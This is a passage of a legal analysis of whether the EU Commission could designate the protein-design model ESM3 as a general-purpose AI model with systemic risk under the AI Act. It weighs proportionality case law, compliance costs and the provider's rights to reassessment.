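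Even a well-evidenced danger might not meet the definition of systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that ESM3 has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, although it cannot do general language tasks such as writing an email. The Commission could argue that it is enough for ESM3 to be as dangerous as those models in biology. EvolutionaryScale could answer that the definition also requires a risk that can spread through the products others build with the model, whereas a virus spreads by infecting people. It would probably also ask why the Commission had chosen ESM3 and not another biological model, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

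A designation could therefore survive review if its file named one version of ESM3, gave the correct compute for that version, explained why protein design counts as a wide range of tasks, and included controlled tests that independent biologists had reviewed. Without a convincing explanation of why ESM3 is general-purpose, the designation would fail however strong the biological evidence was. A designation based on the evidence now public would probably fail for this reason, before the judges considered the biological evidence.

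Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models even if they are not general-purpose. An amendment would take much longer but would cover models like ESM3 more reliably.

### Proportionality for one provider

A provider could accept the Commission's science and still argue that the duties are disproportionate in its case. In *Pfizer*, the court treated the weighing of costs and benefits as part of proportionality. The company had argued that, instead of imposing a ban, the Council could have waited for more research or dealt with the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. The court held that the ban was not manifestly inappropriate, and that protecting health can justify even substantial losses for some companies.

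The provider could also rely on Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. In Amazon's case, the General Court held that a measure interferes with this freedom if it requires a company to take steps that may be costly, significantly affect how it organises its work, or demand difficult technical solutions (paragraph 50). The Article 55 duties clearly require such steps. The EU can justify the interference if it is proportionate and leaves the essence of the freedom intact.

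The EU is in a strong position here. The DSA requires Amazon to pay for independent audits, pay a supervisory fee, publish an archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. The court upheld these duties, noting that Amazon could continue to run its marketplace. Article 55 includes no supervisory fee or public archive, and it lets the provider keep selling its model. The dangers it addresses, such as attacks on computer networks, are at least as serious as the sale of faulty products.

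The cost to a particular company is harder to assess. No impact assessment covered the Article 55 duties, so the provider would have to submit its own accounts. Erben and colleagues cite a training price of $7 million per 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. If a small company trained that model and spent $2 million a year on evaluations, security and incident reports, one year of compliance would cost about a seventh as much as the training. For a model trained with 7 × 10^27 operations, $2 million would be about 0.04% of the training cost, although a company able to train such a model would surely spend more on compliance.

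A small provider could fairly complain about this difference, but it probably would not win an annulment. The General Court accepted in Amazon's case that consumer protection can justify substantial economic harm to individual companies. Under Recital 109 of the AI Act, compliance should also be proportionate to the type of provider, so the AI Office could accept fewer or simpler evaluations from a small company with a mediocre model. A provider should ask for this before suing. If the AI Office refused and insisted on the same programme it expects of OpenAI, the provider would have a better argument against that refusal, or against a later fine, than against the classification.

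The Commission has little room to consider proportionality when it decides on a rebuttal. Article 52(3) requires it to reject arguments that fall short, and it cannot classify a model for only some of the duties. Under Article 52(4), however, it "may" designate a model, so it has a choice. A provider could argue that the Commission should first have requested information or evaluated the model, and designated it only if the findings were worrying. In an urgent case, the Commission could reply that this would take too long.

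ESM3's provider, EvolutionaryScale, could also question whether the duties would achieve anything. People have been able to download the smallest version since 2024, and restricting access now would do little about the copies they already have, which the company cannot delete. The Commission would therefore have a better case for designating a larger version that is still available only through the company's service. Because ESM3 was on the market before August 2025, EvolutionaryScale might also be able to rely on the grace period until August 2027.

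Reassessment matters because the virginiamycin ban was easier to defend as an interim measure that the Commission had to review within two years. EvolutionaryScale could request reassessment six months after a designation and cite, for example, new experiments in which ESM3 gave no useful help. The provider of the model at 2 × 10^25 has no such right, although its model will only fall further behind the most advanced models. If that provider sued, it could argue that an indefinite status without review is disproportionate. The Commission could avoid this problem by agreeing to consider new rebuttals when the facts have changed substantially, and Article 52 does not appear to forbid this.
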